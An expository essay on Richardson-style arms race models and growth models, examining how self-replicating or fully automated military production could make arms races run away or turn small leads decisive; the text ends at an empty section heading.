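# Arms Race Models and Self-Replicating Military Production

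## The question and the concepts it needs

An arms race is a sustained rivalry in which each side acquires military capability partly in response to the other. Britain and Germany had one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union had one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Arms race models describe that response precisely, as equations or as a game, to work out where it leads. The best known is a pair of equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each state's arms rise with the rival's arms and fall with the burden of its own. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain before 1914, which aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined and so needed more ships as those navies grew. Smith also notes that the word "race" is misleading in one respect,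 because rival states, unlike athletes, have no finish line.

Arms races have always drawn on scarce labour and money. A government that wants twice as many warships needs more welders, shipyards and tax revenue, and it has to take them from something else. Machines that build machines would loosen that constraint. If robots can run the mines, steelworks and assembly lines, and those plants produce more robots and plants, a state could repeatedly double its capacity to make weapons without extra workers.

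Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) argues that a confrontation between rough equals would be unstable if military production were based on self-replicating systems or fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence. Gubrud reasons that when production grows exponentially, each generation of machines a state loses by starting late roughly halves its forces relative to its rival's. If this is right, a lead too small to matter in 1914 could decide the contest.

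### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A stock is a quantity that exists at one moment, such as the tanks a country owns. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the tanks it builds in a year. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the firm PrimeBOT raised its assembly capacity from 10 to 240 humanoid robots a day, which is a flow. The firm has built 10,000 robots in all, and subtracting those that have broken down gives a stock. Military spending is a flow and an arsenal is a stock, so a state can outspend its rival for years and still have the smaller arsenal. If one state has 1,000 missiles and builds 50 a year, a rival that has 200 and builds 150 a year needs eight years to catch up.

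An ordinary factory with a steady output adds the same amount to the stock each year. Growth is exponential, meaning that the stock grows by a constant percentage in each period, when the flow depends on the stock, as it does when machines build more machines. A stock that starts at S and has a doubling time of T reaches S × 2^(t/T) after a time t, so ten doublings multiply it by 1,024 and twenty by more than a million. The reproduction rate is the yearly growth rate of productive machinery when its owners reinvest its output in more machinery. With continuous compounding, T is about 0.69 divided by that rate, which gives a doubling time of about ten years at 7 per cent a year and one year at 69 per cent.

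When output doubles every year, each year's production exceeds the total of all earlier years. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to 15, and the next term is 16. After enough doublings, the arsenals that states started with hardly matter, and comparing their forces amounts to comparing their factories.

The constant percentage growth rate is an assumption. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, point out that the rate stays constant if robot technology doesn't change, but would double if robots became twice as easy to make, and growth would then be faster than exponential. Shortages of ore or electricity would lower the rate.

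### Factories that make factories

In self-replicating production, a set of machines and factories can together make more of themselves with little or no human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to involve machines across many plants, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and they doubt that any individual robot will be able to copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann did imagine a single machine that could, by picking the pieces it needs from a sea of spare parts, assembling a duplicate and then copying its own instructions into it, but the military question does not depend on any such device.

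Freitas and Zachary (1981) sketched a system of this kind for the Moon, in work from a NASA summer study. Mining robots deliver soil to a chemical sector, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication sector turns those elements into parts, and an assembly sector turns the parts into machines. Some of those machines add to the system's mining, fabrication and assembly equipment, so a 100-ton "seed" grows outward at an increasing rate.

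Engineers say that such a system has closure if it can make every part it contains, in sufficient number and fast enough. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that the factories of the United States, taken as a whole, can produce more factories, since the present ones could have come from nowhere else. Closure is therefore not new, and according to Davidson and Hadshar, growth today is limited because factories need human operators and only a small part of existing machinery makes more machinery. Freitas and Merkle apply the term "self-replicating" even to an economy that people run. For arms races, the narrower definition, which excludes such economies, is more useful because the supply of workers grows slowly, and a factory system that needs workers cannot grow faster than that supply for long.

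Closure can also be partial. Freitas and Merkle review design studies for space factories that reached 90 to 96 per cent closure and imported the remaining "vitamin parts". Microchips are the leading example, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A state whose robot industry makes 96 per cent of its own equipment by weight but imports its chips can still expand only as fast as its chip supply.

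### A runaway race and a decisive lead

Two different things could go wrong when military production starts to double. One is a runaway race, in which total arms grow without settling at an equilibrium, whatever happens to the balance between the sides. The other is a decisive lead, a ratio of forces or output large enough for one side to impose its will at a cost it accepts. Suppose that state A has 100 units of force, state B has 90, and both then grow a thousandfold:

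| | State A | State B | Total | A's surplus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 190 | 10 | 1.11 |
| After thousandfold growth | 100,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 1.11 |

The total has run away while the balance has stayed the same. A's surplus of 10,000 would be enough to crush a third country whose forces had not grown, or to overwhelm a defence of fixed size, but B's forces have grown too. The balance can also be lopsided without a runaway. For example, two states could stop arming at a combined total of 1,000, with 900 on one side and 100 on the other.

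The two are easy to confuse because the field uses "unstable" for both. Smith uses the word in its mathematical sense, for a race that diverges from equilibrium, for instance through exponential growth on both sides, and warns that this is different from strategic instability. Gubrud calls an arms race unstable if surging ahead of a competitor can bring a significant advantage. The race in the table is plainly unstable in Smith's sense, but whether it is unstable in Gubrud's depends on what either side would gain from a sudden extra effort.

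There is also no agreed size at which a lead becomes decisive. Gubrud thought that a ratio of a few to one might assure the success of a surprise attack. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a simulation study for the research organisation RAND, uses a hundredfold gap in income between leader and follower to classify its most severe results, but the concept itself has no numerical threshold. The two figures measure different things, and the difference between them suggests how much depends on the weapons, the stakes and whether the weaker side can retaliate.

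### Three sources of a small difference

A state can get ahead by spending a larger share of its output on arms, by starting earlier, or by doubling faster. These have quite different effects on the ratio.

The military burden is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). If two economies are equal in size and growth, and one spends 6 per cent of GDP on arms while the other spends 5, the first buys 1.2 times as much each year, however large both become. But higher military spending can also slow growth. *The Economics of War* (2026) studies this with an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, so reinvestment does not meet diminishing returns. In its baseline case, military spending lowers the fraction of output that goes back into capital, and with it the long-run growth rate. This trade-off is severe when capital reproduces quickly. If robots double in number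 every year, a state that builds a weapon instead of a robot today will have 1,024 fewer robots in ten years. The model treats arms purely as current expenditure, however, and the trade-off would be less severe if plants could switch from missiles to machine tools at short notice.

A side that starts earlier leads its rival by a ratio of 2^(d/T), where d is the rival's delay and T is the doubling time. A one-year lead gives an advantage of about 7 per cent when the doubling time is ten years, and two to one when it is one year. Gubrud was considering molecular machines that might copy themselves in fifteen minutes, though nobody has built them. At that speed, a fifteen-minute delay would also produce a two-to-one ratio. The effect of a lead therefore depends on the doubling time as well as the lead's length. If both sides then double at the same speed, the ratio stays constant.

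Faster doubling is the dangerous advantage because it keeps shifting the ratio between the two sides for as long as growth lasts, whereas a head start or a heavier military burden shifts it once. If both sides start with 100 units, and one doubles every 12 months and the other every 15, then after ten years the faster state has doubled ten times and the slower one eight times. The faster state has 102,400 units and the slower one 25,600, a ratio of four to one. After another ten years the ratio is sixteen to one. Gubrud considered exactly matched technologies unrealistic, since one side's machines would reproduce more quickly or its territory would hold more resources. He also saw that a state that knew its technology or resources were inferior might begin its build-up early and in secret to compensate.

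### Three proposed limits

Diminishing returns set in when each added machine contributes less than the one before because energy, ore, land or a vital component becomes scarce. Gubrud expected a replicating arms race to slow only when the competitors had begun to exhaust their matter and energy. A head start loses its value once the late starter also reaches its resource limits, and the balance then depends on the resources each side controls. A leader would have to use its advantage, or seize more resources with it, before the follower caught up.

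Deterrence can limit what a state gains from having a larger force, without changing the ratio of forces. A state with a few nuclear missiles that would survive a first strike may be safe from a rival with ten times its drones. Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until the new machines were very refined, although he believed mass shelters and cheap interceptors could eventually make a small arsenal less effective. A shifting balance of forces can also provoke war. A state may start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, or a pre-emptive one because it believes an enemy attack is imminent.

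A balancing coalition is an alliance that weaker states form to stop a stronger one from dominating. If a third state with 40 units joins B in the table's first row, A's 100 units face 130. Followers can also shorten their doubling times through diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology by trade, copying, hiring or theft. Sytsma counts diffusion among the forces that can make an early lead fade.

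### What the evidence can show

No country has self-replicating industry in December 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that even at a Chinese humanoid robot plant whose slogan is "robots making robots", the robots unstack, load and carry alongside human staff. The ambition is old. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese company's 1980 plan for a plant where 100 people would supervise robots building robots. Nobody has therefore observed two states whose arms output doubles every year, so all the evidence is indirect.

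Mathematical theory can establish what follows from given assumptions, such as the exact condition under which an arms race escalates without limit, but it does not supply the parameter values and sometimes leaves even their meaning open. Smith notes that the term for a state's own arms in Richardson's equations could represent economic exhaustion, the speed at which a state adjusts towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia. Simulations of leaders and followers partly address the lack of known values by trying thousands of combinations, which shows which conditions make a lead fade and which make it compound. Sytsma presents the results as structural patterns under idealised conditions, not as precise forecasts. The model tracks the gap in technology, deployment and income, and does not include weapons.

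Most of the argument depends on the doubling time, for which there are engineering estimates. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would initially be about a year, whereas the world's robots took six years to double most recently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a doubling time of months quite possible even if robots finance their own expansion. Such figures are based on the prices, wages and output of factories that people still run. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note, and in one passage they say "a few years" instead. The difference matters because a one-year lead gives a four-to-one advantage in machines if they double in six months, but only about 1.26 to 1 if they take three years.

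Military budgets record what real rivals did, which no model can. But they measure what a state spends, not the capability it gets, and Smith cautions that when two budgets rise together, the cause may lie inside each country or in a third country that worries both. Combat models and battle records bear on a later question, whether more weapons lead to victory. Some of this work uses a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' military efforts into each side's chance of winning. The history of deterrence and alliances is the only direct evidence on whether states with a lead used it and whether their neighbours combined against them. The cases are few, and in all of them the leader's arms industry still needed workers.

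## Richardson's equations and what makes a race run away

If x is the stock of arms that state A holds, y the stock that state B holds and t the time in years, Richardson's two equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms rise or fall. A's reaction coefficient, k, is the number of units A adds each year for every unit B holds. At k = 0.3, a rival arsenal of 100 missiles leads A to add 30 a year. The fatigue coefficient, a, is how much each unit A already holds slows its build-up, so at a = 0.5 an arsenal of 100 missiles slows it by 50 a year. Grievance, g, is the rate at which A would arm even if neither side had any weapons. For B, the coefficients l, b and h correspond to k, a and g respectively.

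Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, supposed that the motives behind these terms are common to mankind, although the numbers may differ between nations. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that he also let grievance be negative for a contented nation. In his model, if arms and grievances are all zero, they stay at zero. If two states scrap their weapons but keep their grievances, they begin to rearm at once, at the rates g and h. Disarmament by one side does not last either, because that side still reacts to the other's arsenal.

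### Where the arms settle

In equilibrium neither arsenal changes, so both rates are zero. A's equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a, and B's gives y = (lx + h)/b. Solving the two together gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1, the numerator of each fraction is 0.8 and the denominator is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so each side holds 5 units at equilibrium. At that level, fear adds 1.5 units a year, grievance adds 1 and fatigue removes 2.5.

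An equilibrium matters only if the two states return to it after a disturbance. Suppose B acquires one extra unit. A's preferred level rises by k/a, which is 0.6 of a unit, and B's preferred level then rises by l/b times that, or 0.36. Each full round of reaction is 0.36 times the size of the previous one, so the disturbance dies out. In general the multiplier for each round is kl/ab, and the equilibrium is stable when

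ab > kl

For the race to be stable, the product of the two fatigue coefficients must exceed the product of the two reaction coefficients. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* proves this using departures from equilibrium, which grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. This equation always has two real solutions, and both are negative exactly when ab > kl. In the example they are −0.2 and −0.8 per year.

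If kl exceeds ab and both sides have grievances, the formulas give negative levels of arms, so no resting point exists and the race runs away. Two contented states can also enter a runaway race. With k = l = 0.7, a = b = 0.5 and g = h = −1, the equilibrium is again 5 units each, but it is unstable. If both start at 4, they disarm, and if both start at 6, they arm without limit, even though neither has a grievance against the other. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions was defensiveness of this kind.

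### Machines that reproduce

Richardson's states build every weapon out of an economy that the equations leave out. The following version, in which the arms sector also enlarges itself, is an original illustration and not a published model. Missiles do not build missiles, so x and y now have to stand for weapons and arms factories together, in fixed proportions. If this combined stock reproduces at a rate r, it adds rx a year to A's side and ry to B's:

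dx/dt = ky − (a − r)x + g

dy/dt = lx − (b − r)y + h

Reproduction therefore works as negative fatigue. In the example each side's equilibrium becomes 1/(0.2 − r):

| Reproduction rate r, per year | Doubling time from reproduction alone | Equilibrium for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 10 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 20 |
| 0.19 | 3.6 years | 100 |
| 0.20 or more | 3.5 years or less | none |

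Increases in r have by far the largest effect near the threshold. Raising r from 0 to 0.10 adds 5 units to each arsenal, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.19 adds 80. Near the threshold, a modest improvement in robotics could therefore greatly enlarge the arsenals in a stable rivalry before any runaway began.

Between r = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the race runs away only because the two states react to each other. If B stopped reacting, both arsenals would settle. Above 0.5, reproduction outpaces fatigue, and each arsenal would grow even without a rival. The one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimate corresponds to r = 0.69, which is above 0.5, but the coefficients in the example are arbitrary, so the threshold of 0.2 is not a forecast. If fatigue reflects the strain on workers and taxpayers, machines that need neither would lower a as well as raise r.

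For unequal states the stability condition becomes (a − r₁)(b − r₂) > kl, with both brackets positive, where r₁ and r₂ are the two reproduction rates. The brackets must be positive because two negative brackets also have a positive product, so an explosive race can satisfy the inequality.

### The total and the balance

When the two states have equal coefficients, adding the equations gives the behaviour of total arms, and subtracting them gives the behaviour of A's surplus over B:

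d(x + y)/dt = (k − a + r)(x + y) + g + h

d(x − y)/dt = (r − a − k)(x − y) + g − h

Richardson tested the sum, without r, on the budgets of the two European alliances in 1909–13 and estimated k − a at about 0.73 per year.

The growth rates of the total and the surplus differ by 2k, so if k is positive the total always outgrows the surplus. The ratio of A's arms to B's then tends to one, even when both arsenals grow without limit. Suppose A starts with 200 units and B with 100, and r is 0.69. The total grows at 49 per cent a year and the surplus shrinks at 11 per cent. After five years the two sides together hold about 3,500 units, and the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.03. If r is above 0.8, the surplus grows too, but more slowly than the total.

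This happens because each side reacts to the other's arsenal and not to its own. In the first year B, the weaker state, adds 60 units because it fears A's 200, while A adds only 30 because it fears B's 100.

Faster reproduction does not speed up the move towards parity, however, because A's surplus as a share of the total shrinks at the rate 2k (0.6 a year in the example), which does not depend on r. If machines doubled every month, the total would grow more than three-thousandfold in a year, but a ratio that started at two to one would fall only to 1.45 to one. States with such machines would probably also react faster, which would raise k. But if ministries and parliaments still made procurement decisions at the old pace, the balance would stay lopsided through many doublings.

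Richardson also tried equations in which a state reacts to the gap between the arsenals, K(y − x), rather than to the size of the rival's arsenal. That version is stable for all positive coefficients, and he rejected it as inadequate because arms races do occur. If the arsenals can reproduce and both states have the same coefficients, the combined arsenal grows at rate r − a, so the race runs away whenever r exceeds a. The reaction coefficient K affects only how quickly the ratio of the two arsenals approaches one.

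### What breaks the pull towards parity

Equal coefficients are a strong assumption. If the stocks reproduce at different rates, and d is A's advantage in net growth (r₁ − a for A minus r₂ − b for B), then in a runaway race the ratio of A's arms to B's settles at

[d + √(d² + 4kl)] / 2l

For the two states whose arms double every 12 and every 15 months, the ratio now levels off instead of climbing past sixteen to one. It settles at 1.26 to one with k = l = 0.3, and at 4.8 to one with reactions a tenth as strong. A still stays permanently ahead because its arms double faster, but the ratio stops growing as long as B keeps reacting in full. If the states differ only in their reaction coefficients, the ratio tends to the square root of k/l, so a state that reacts four times as strongly as its rival ends up with twice the arms.

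"In full" is the doubtful part. The equations require B to add l units for each unit A holds, however small B is. If A has a hundred times B's arms, then at l = 0.3 B must build thirty times its existing arsenal within a year, and nothing in the model accounts for the steel, power or factories. This capacity has to come from the civilian economy, which the arms sector would eventually outgrow. Suppose, then, that B's reaction can never exceed 3 units a year:

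| Case, with a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3, g = h = 1 | Total arms | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.15 for both | settles at 40 | 1 |
| r = 0.30 for both | grows without limit | tends to 1 |
| r = 0.69 for A and 0.55 for B | grows without limit | tends to 1.26 |
| r = 0.30 for both, B's reaction limited | settles at 55 | 1.75 |
| r = 0.70 for both, B's reaction limited | grows without limit | eventually rises by about 0.3 a year, without limit |

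In the fourth case, the limit ends the runaway because A has less to react to, but it leaves B with 20 units against A's 35. In the fifth, both arsenals grow through reproduction alone, and B's reaction becomes negligible by comparison. A's lead grows steadily, even though its machines are no better than B's.

Arms race models have long included limits on a state's response. In Richardson's own nonlinear variant, the "submissiveness" model, a state that falls too far behind begins to give up. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, considered a 1967 model by Caspary the most elaborate treatment of economic burdens up to then.

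In *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race*, Metz and Viorel (2020) modelled what a state gives up when it responds to a rival. They combined Richardson-type equations for security with a standard growth model with diminishing returns to capital. A state's security depends on its capital relative to its rival's, and the less secure state diverts more resources to defence. Neither economy can grow without limit. If the two have the same technology, a state that starts with a quarter of its rival's capital catches up completely. But when Metz and Viorel gave one state technology 1.2 times as productive, it ended with 2.2 times as much capital per worker. Without military spending, the ratio would be only about 1.3. The weaker state's defence spending slows its investment, so its reaction widens the gap instead of narrowing it as in Richardson's model. Which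 effect is stronger depends on whether a state can arm without slowing its own growth, which is harder to do when machines reproduce.

### Slow reactions

Richardson's states react at once. Real ones need time to gather intelligence, vote the money and build the factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied equations in which both the reaction to the rival and the fatigue from one's own arms depend on arsenals as they were τ years earlier. They proved that when ab > kl, the equilibrium is stable if and only if τ is below

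π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

In the worked example, the limit without reproduction is 1.96 years. An earlier analysis by Hill overestimated the limit by a factor of three, which would give 5.9 years here.

With equal coefficients the formula reduces to π/[2(a + k)], the delay at which the difference between the two sides' arms becomes unstable. Total arms would stay stable up to a delay of π/[2(a − k)], or 7.9 years. With a delay slightly over two years, A and B would therefore take turns in the lead, in a cycle of roughly eight years with growing swings, while total arms stayed stable. In the original model stronger fatigue only helps stability, but with delayed responses it shortens the permissible delay, because a state that responds late to its own excess overshoots in the other direction.

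Faria and Martynyuk also found that when hostility is nonlinear, the equilibrium can give way to regular cycles at the threshold, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. Depending on the form of the hostility terms, nearby paths either approach the cycle, so that arms rise and fall within bounds, or move away from it, which Faria and Martynyuk interpret as the catastrophic case. For zero hostility and coefficients that change over time, they give a stricter test that is sufficient but not necessary for stability. For each side, the ratio of reaction to fatigue, plus the sum of the two coefficients accumulated over the delay, must remain below one. With the example's values, this limits the delay to half a year.

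Faria and Martynyuk conclude that past a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. Their conclusion depends on fatigue being delayed too, but a finance ministry usually learns of its own country's spending sooner than of a rival's secret programme. If fatigue acts at once and only the reaction to the rival is delayed, the condition ab > kl guarantees stability however long the delay.

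For reproducing arsenals, unequal delays are more dangerous than long ones. Suppose A and B have equal coefficients and each side's own fatigue and reproduction act immediately, but A reacts to B at once while B reacts to A after τ years. In a runaway race with doubling time T, the ratio of A's arms to B's settles at 2^(τ/2T). A two-year lag leaves B with about 7 per cent fewer arms than A if arsenals double every ten years, half as many if they double every year, and a quarter as many if they double every six months. The exponent is half that of a simple head start because A also arms less when its rival is smaller.

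### Three states

Smith points out that three states can form an unstable group even if every pair among them is stable. Martins (2021) shows why in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, which works out the case of n identical states that each react equally to all the others. In the notation used here, their common level of arms grows at rate (n − 1)k − a, while differences between them shrink at rate a + k. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the common rate is −0.2 for two states and +0.1 for three, because the third state doubles the fear each one feels but leaves fatigue unchanged. With reproduction, arms settle only if r is below a − (n − 1)k. If a is still 0.5 and k is 0.2, that limit is 0.3 for two states but 0.1 for three, so machines that reproduce too slowly to destabilise two states could still destabilise three.

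Martins concludes that no international system can remain stable with an arbitrary number of members, which holds if each newcomer frightens everyone as much as the existing rivals do. Allies do not usually arm against each other. If two of the three states in the example react only to the third, the equilibrium returns, with the two allies holding about 11 units each and the third state about 16. This equilibrium is only narrowly stable, and a reproduction rate of 0.08 would remove it.

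In a group of states, as in a pair, whether the race runs away is a separate question from whether the arsenals converge. Whenever identical states run away together, their arsenals also converge, and three converge faster than two because each state that lags reacts to two larger rivals.

### Governments that stop to think

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Michael Intriligator spent much of his career on the case where people do think. His *Some simple models of arms races* (1964) replaced automatic reactions with curves showing a state's best stock of weapons given its opponent's stock. Smith reports that in 1975 Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from optimal strategies in a nuclear war.

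A simplified version shows how the connection works. Suppose each of B's missiles can destroy f of A's missiles in a first strike, and A wants N missiles to survive so that it can retaliate. A then needs fy + N missiles. If it closes a fraction a of the gap between this target and its present stock each year, then

dx/dt = a(fy + N − x) = afy − ax + aN

This is Richardson's equation with k = af and g = aN. The reaction coefficient now reflects the accuracy of enemy missiles, and "grievance" reflects the size of the desired reserve. The worked example has f = 0.6 and N = 2. If B reasons the same way, the condition ab > kl means that the product of the two values of f must be less than one. A race between equals therefore runs away when one missile can destroy more than one enemy missile, as a missile with several accurate warheads might.

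Self-replicating production would let such governments reach their targets sooner, which means a higher *a*, but the speed of adjustment cancels out of the stability condition. Arms would run away only if the new machines also made attack more effective or led governments to want more arms. Subtracting *r* from fatigue, by contrast, assumes that the arms sector keeps reproducing whether or not anyone wants its output, but a government could switch its factories to tractors. The case for including *r* is that a rival may fear factories that can switch back to weapons.

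*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) models each government as dividing its output between consumption and weapons to maximise its welfare over time. Each extra weapon adds less to a government's defence than the one before. Finite equilibrium arsenals then exist, and they are stable if each side takes the other's current arsenal as given. This result holds even when the model includes missile flight times and uncertainty about which enemy silos are already empty. If governments instead use the rival's rate of arming to predict its future arsenal, stability is in doubt. When arms double every year, a government that ignores the rate of growth greatly underestimates its rival's future arsenal, so the assumption that gives stability is the less plausible of the two.

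### Do increasing returns end the Richardson paradigm?

*Increasing returns to scale and the arms race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1999) raises a more basic objection to Richardson's model, which it says assumes constant or diminishing returns. The paper argues that modern weapons depend more and more on electronics, computers and software, so their production shows increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Software is the clearest case, since the first copy may cost billions and the next almost nothing. The paper concludes that a new paradigm should replace Richardson's model.

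Their main result is that a race can have several stable equilibria, some better for both sides than others. Suppose a state that faces fewer than 40 enemy drones is content with 10, while one that faces 40 or more finds it worthwhile to build an automated plant and hold 100. Two such states can settle at 10 each or at 100 each. The balance is the same, but the higher level costs far more. An arms control agreement that closed both plants would not need permanent enforcement, because at 10 each neither side would want to reopen its own. Richardson's linear equations cannot produce more than one equilibrium when their lines are not parallel, since two such lines cross only once.

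Brito and Intriligator add that rivals may specialise in different weapons and trade them with each other, and that a third country may sell to both. Smith argues that increasing returns strengthen whichever state already dominates a technology, so weaker opponents have reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism.

Self-replication in itself gives constant rather than increasing returns, since two identical seed factories with twice the ore and energy produce twice as much as one. The exponential growth comes from reinvesting output over time, as in the AK model. Self-replication adds only a linear term, rx, to the equations, so the modified version has at most one equilibrium and Richardson's framework still applies.

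Some features that usually accompany self-replication do bring increasing returns. A state has to pay for robot designs and control software only once, however many robots it builds. A factory system may also need a minimum size to reach closure, the ability to make all its own parts. A small state might never reach that size, and the pull towards parity would not help it. Finally, if a state's machines improve as it builds more of them, r rises with the size of its stock, and the larger side's machines reproduce faster.

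The sum-and-difference calculation shows that, with otherwise equal coefficients, this last effect breaks parity in a runaway race if each doubling of a state's stock raises its reproduction rate by more than about 1.4k. At k = 0.3 that is 0.42 a year, enough to cut a twelve-month doubling time to seven and a half months after the stock doubles once. If learning is weaker than this, the reaction term still pulls the two sides together, but if it is stronger, even the smallest initial lead grows unless the follower can also learn from the leader's experience.

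## Growth models and the value of a small lead

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or technology, limit the scale of industry and war today, because they tire, make mistakes and resist senseless fighting. The warning about molecular machines therefore also applies to any production system that needs no people, since such a system can in principle copy itself, though one that works with bulk materials will do so much more slowly than molecular machines.

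After N generations of copying, one machine becomes 2^N machines. A rival one generation behind has 2^(N−1), half as many, however large N is. A rival two generations behind is outnumbered four to one. Gubrud thought a few-to-one advantage might assure a successful surprise attack, and a lead of about two generations would give that advantage. Two generations take half an hour if machines copy themselves in fifteen minutes, and two years if factories double every year.

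This assumes that the rivals have roughly equal technology and resources, so a generation takes the same time on both sides. It also assumes that matter and energy stay plentiful until late in the race, and that replicators can be turned into weapons quickly. In Gubrud's scenario, the first machines build a second set of production systems, which build the weapons, and each step takes minutes to hours. The assumption of quick conversion is the weakest one for ordinary factories, since a plant may need months of retooling before it makes its first missile. The calculation also leaves out the share of its output that a state gives to weapons, which growth models take into account.

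### Machines or weapons

The AK model suits an economy in which machines do all the work and ore and energy are plentiful. K is the stock of productive machinery, A is what each unit of it produces in a year, and total output is AK. Suppose that the military takes a share m of output, that a fraction s of the rest goes into new machinery, and that a fraction δ of existing machinery wears out each year. The stock then grows at the yearly rate

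g = s(1 − m)A − δ

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) get the same steady exponential growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, using a model in which investment pays for artificial workers as well as ordinary capital.

Each percentage point of military burden lowers growth by sA percentage points. In *The Economics of War*, published in March 2026, Chakraborty uses s = 0.2 and A = 0.3, so a point of burden lowers growth by only 0.06 points. If all output goes back into machinery that doubles every year, sA is 0.69, and a point of burden lowers growth by more than eleven times as much.

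Chakraborty also considers a version in which military research makes the whole economy more productive, up to a point. Productivity becomes

A(m) = A₀(1 + φm − χm²)

with φ = 5 and χ = 60. The growth rate then follows a hump-shaped curve. It rises from 1.0 per cent a year with no military spending to a peak of about 1.4 per cent at a burden of 3.2 per cent, falls back to 1.0 per cent at a burden of 6.6, and turns negative at just under 10.

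Chakraborty chose φ and χ to give a plausible hump and did not estimate them from data. These two parameters alone determine where the peak falls. Chakraborty suggests that a higher saving rate, s, could also move it, but in the equation s only stretches the curve vertically. The paper's simulation of a war between the United States and Iran also depends heavily on chosen numbers. American growth falls from 3.5 to 2.4 per cent when the military burden doubles from 3.5 to 7 per cent of GDP, but nearly all of that fall comes from an assumed loss of 1 per cent of capital a year to enemy action. The extra arms spending accounts for about a tenth of a percentage point. The hump is therefore a possibility, but it is less firmly established than the model's loss of investment.

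### Share, start date and speed

The following example is an original illustration. Two states each begin with one unit of machinery, which would double every year if all output went into more machinery. Nothing wears out, and whatever does not become weapons becomes machines. Weapons and machines cost the same per unit. If T is the doubling time, a state with a constant burden m has built this many units of weapons after t years:

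m/(1 − m) × (2^((1 − m)t/T) − 1)

With a burden of 2 per cent, that comes to 18 units after ten years. The table shows what happens when one of the two states changes one thing, with its weapons given as a multiple of its rival's.

| What one state changes | After 10 years, doubling yearly | After 20 years, doubling yearly | After 10 years, doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms at 4% of output, not 2% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
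| Starts one year earlier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Doubles in one-twelfth less time | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

In the slow economy in the last column, the military budget is nearly all that matters. A state can offset a rival's head start or slightly better factories with a modest rise in spending. But when machines double every year, a one-year head start or a doubling time of 11 months instead of 12 is worth about as much after a decade as doubling the military budget. A rival would also notice a budget of 4 per cent much more easily than a month's difference in doubling time.

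After ten years the state that arms at 4 per cent has 1.8 times its rival's weapons, but its heavier burden has left it with 13 per cent fewer machines, so its advantage is shrinking. Its rival would overtake it in total weapons after about 51 years, but that would take about 51 doublings, and any real economy would run out of resources first.

If military research sped up the copying of machines, a state could gain both weapons and growth. The net gain in investment at the peak of Chakraborty's curve is about 6 per cent, which would cut a twelve-month doubling time to 11.3 months. But the curve's numbers are invented, and nothing suggests they would apply to an automated economy.

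### When to stop building machines

A constant burden is a poor plan for a state that knows when it will fight. With n years left before the war, one unit of output can become either one weapon or one machine that makes A weapons a year, for a total of A × n by the time the war starts. The machine is better if A × n is more than one. To have the most weapons when the war starts, a state should therefore reinvest all its output until 1/A years beforehand and then make only weapons.

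Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, proves this for a factory that can either sell its output or use it to expand. When A is one, the owner should reinvest everything until one year before the end, then sell everything. If the whole period is shorter than a year, the owner should sell from the first day. The proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard test for the best plan over time, to track how the value of one extra unit of capacity changes. The owner should switch to selling when that value has fallen to the value of a unit sold.

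With machines that double every year, A is 0.69 and the switch comes about 17 months before the war. By then one unit of machinery has grown to 377, which make 377 units of weapons in the remaining time. The best constant burden, about 17 per cent, yields only 64 units of weapons.

Hall reached a similar rule from the opposite direction in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, by asking how soon a population of replicators could finish a job of a given size. The replicators should copy themselves until their combined size is 69 per cent of the job, then all switch to the job, which takes another 1.44 generations. In Hall's example, a simple molecular machine that copies itself in 28 hours would need more than 600 years to build a far more complex machine alone. If it first copies itself for 17 generations, it becomes 131,072 machines in 472 hours, and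 together they finish the job in another 42 hours.

Both rules assume that the same machines can make either product. Calogero also solves a two-sector case, in which one sector makes investment goods and the other has to be built up before it can make anything for final use. The switch then comes 2/A years before the end. A state whose arms plants are separate from its machine-building plants therefore switches almost three years before the war instead of 17 months, and ends with an arsenal of about 277 units instead of 377. If its plants are convertible but take six months to retool, it ends with about 266.

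### Caught before the switch

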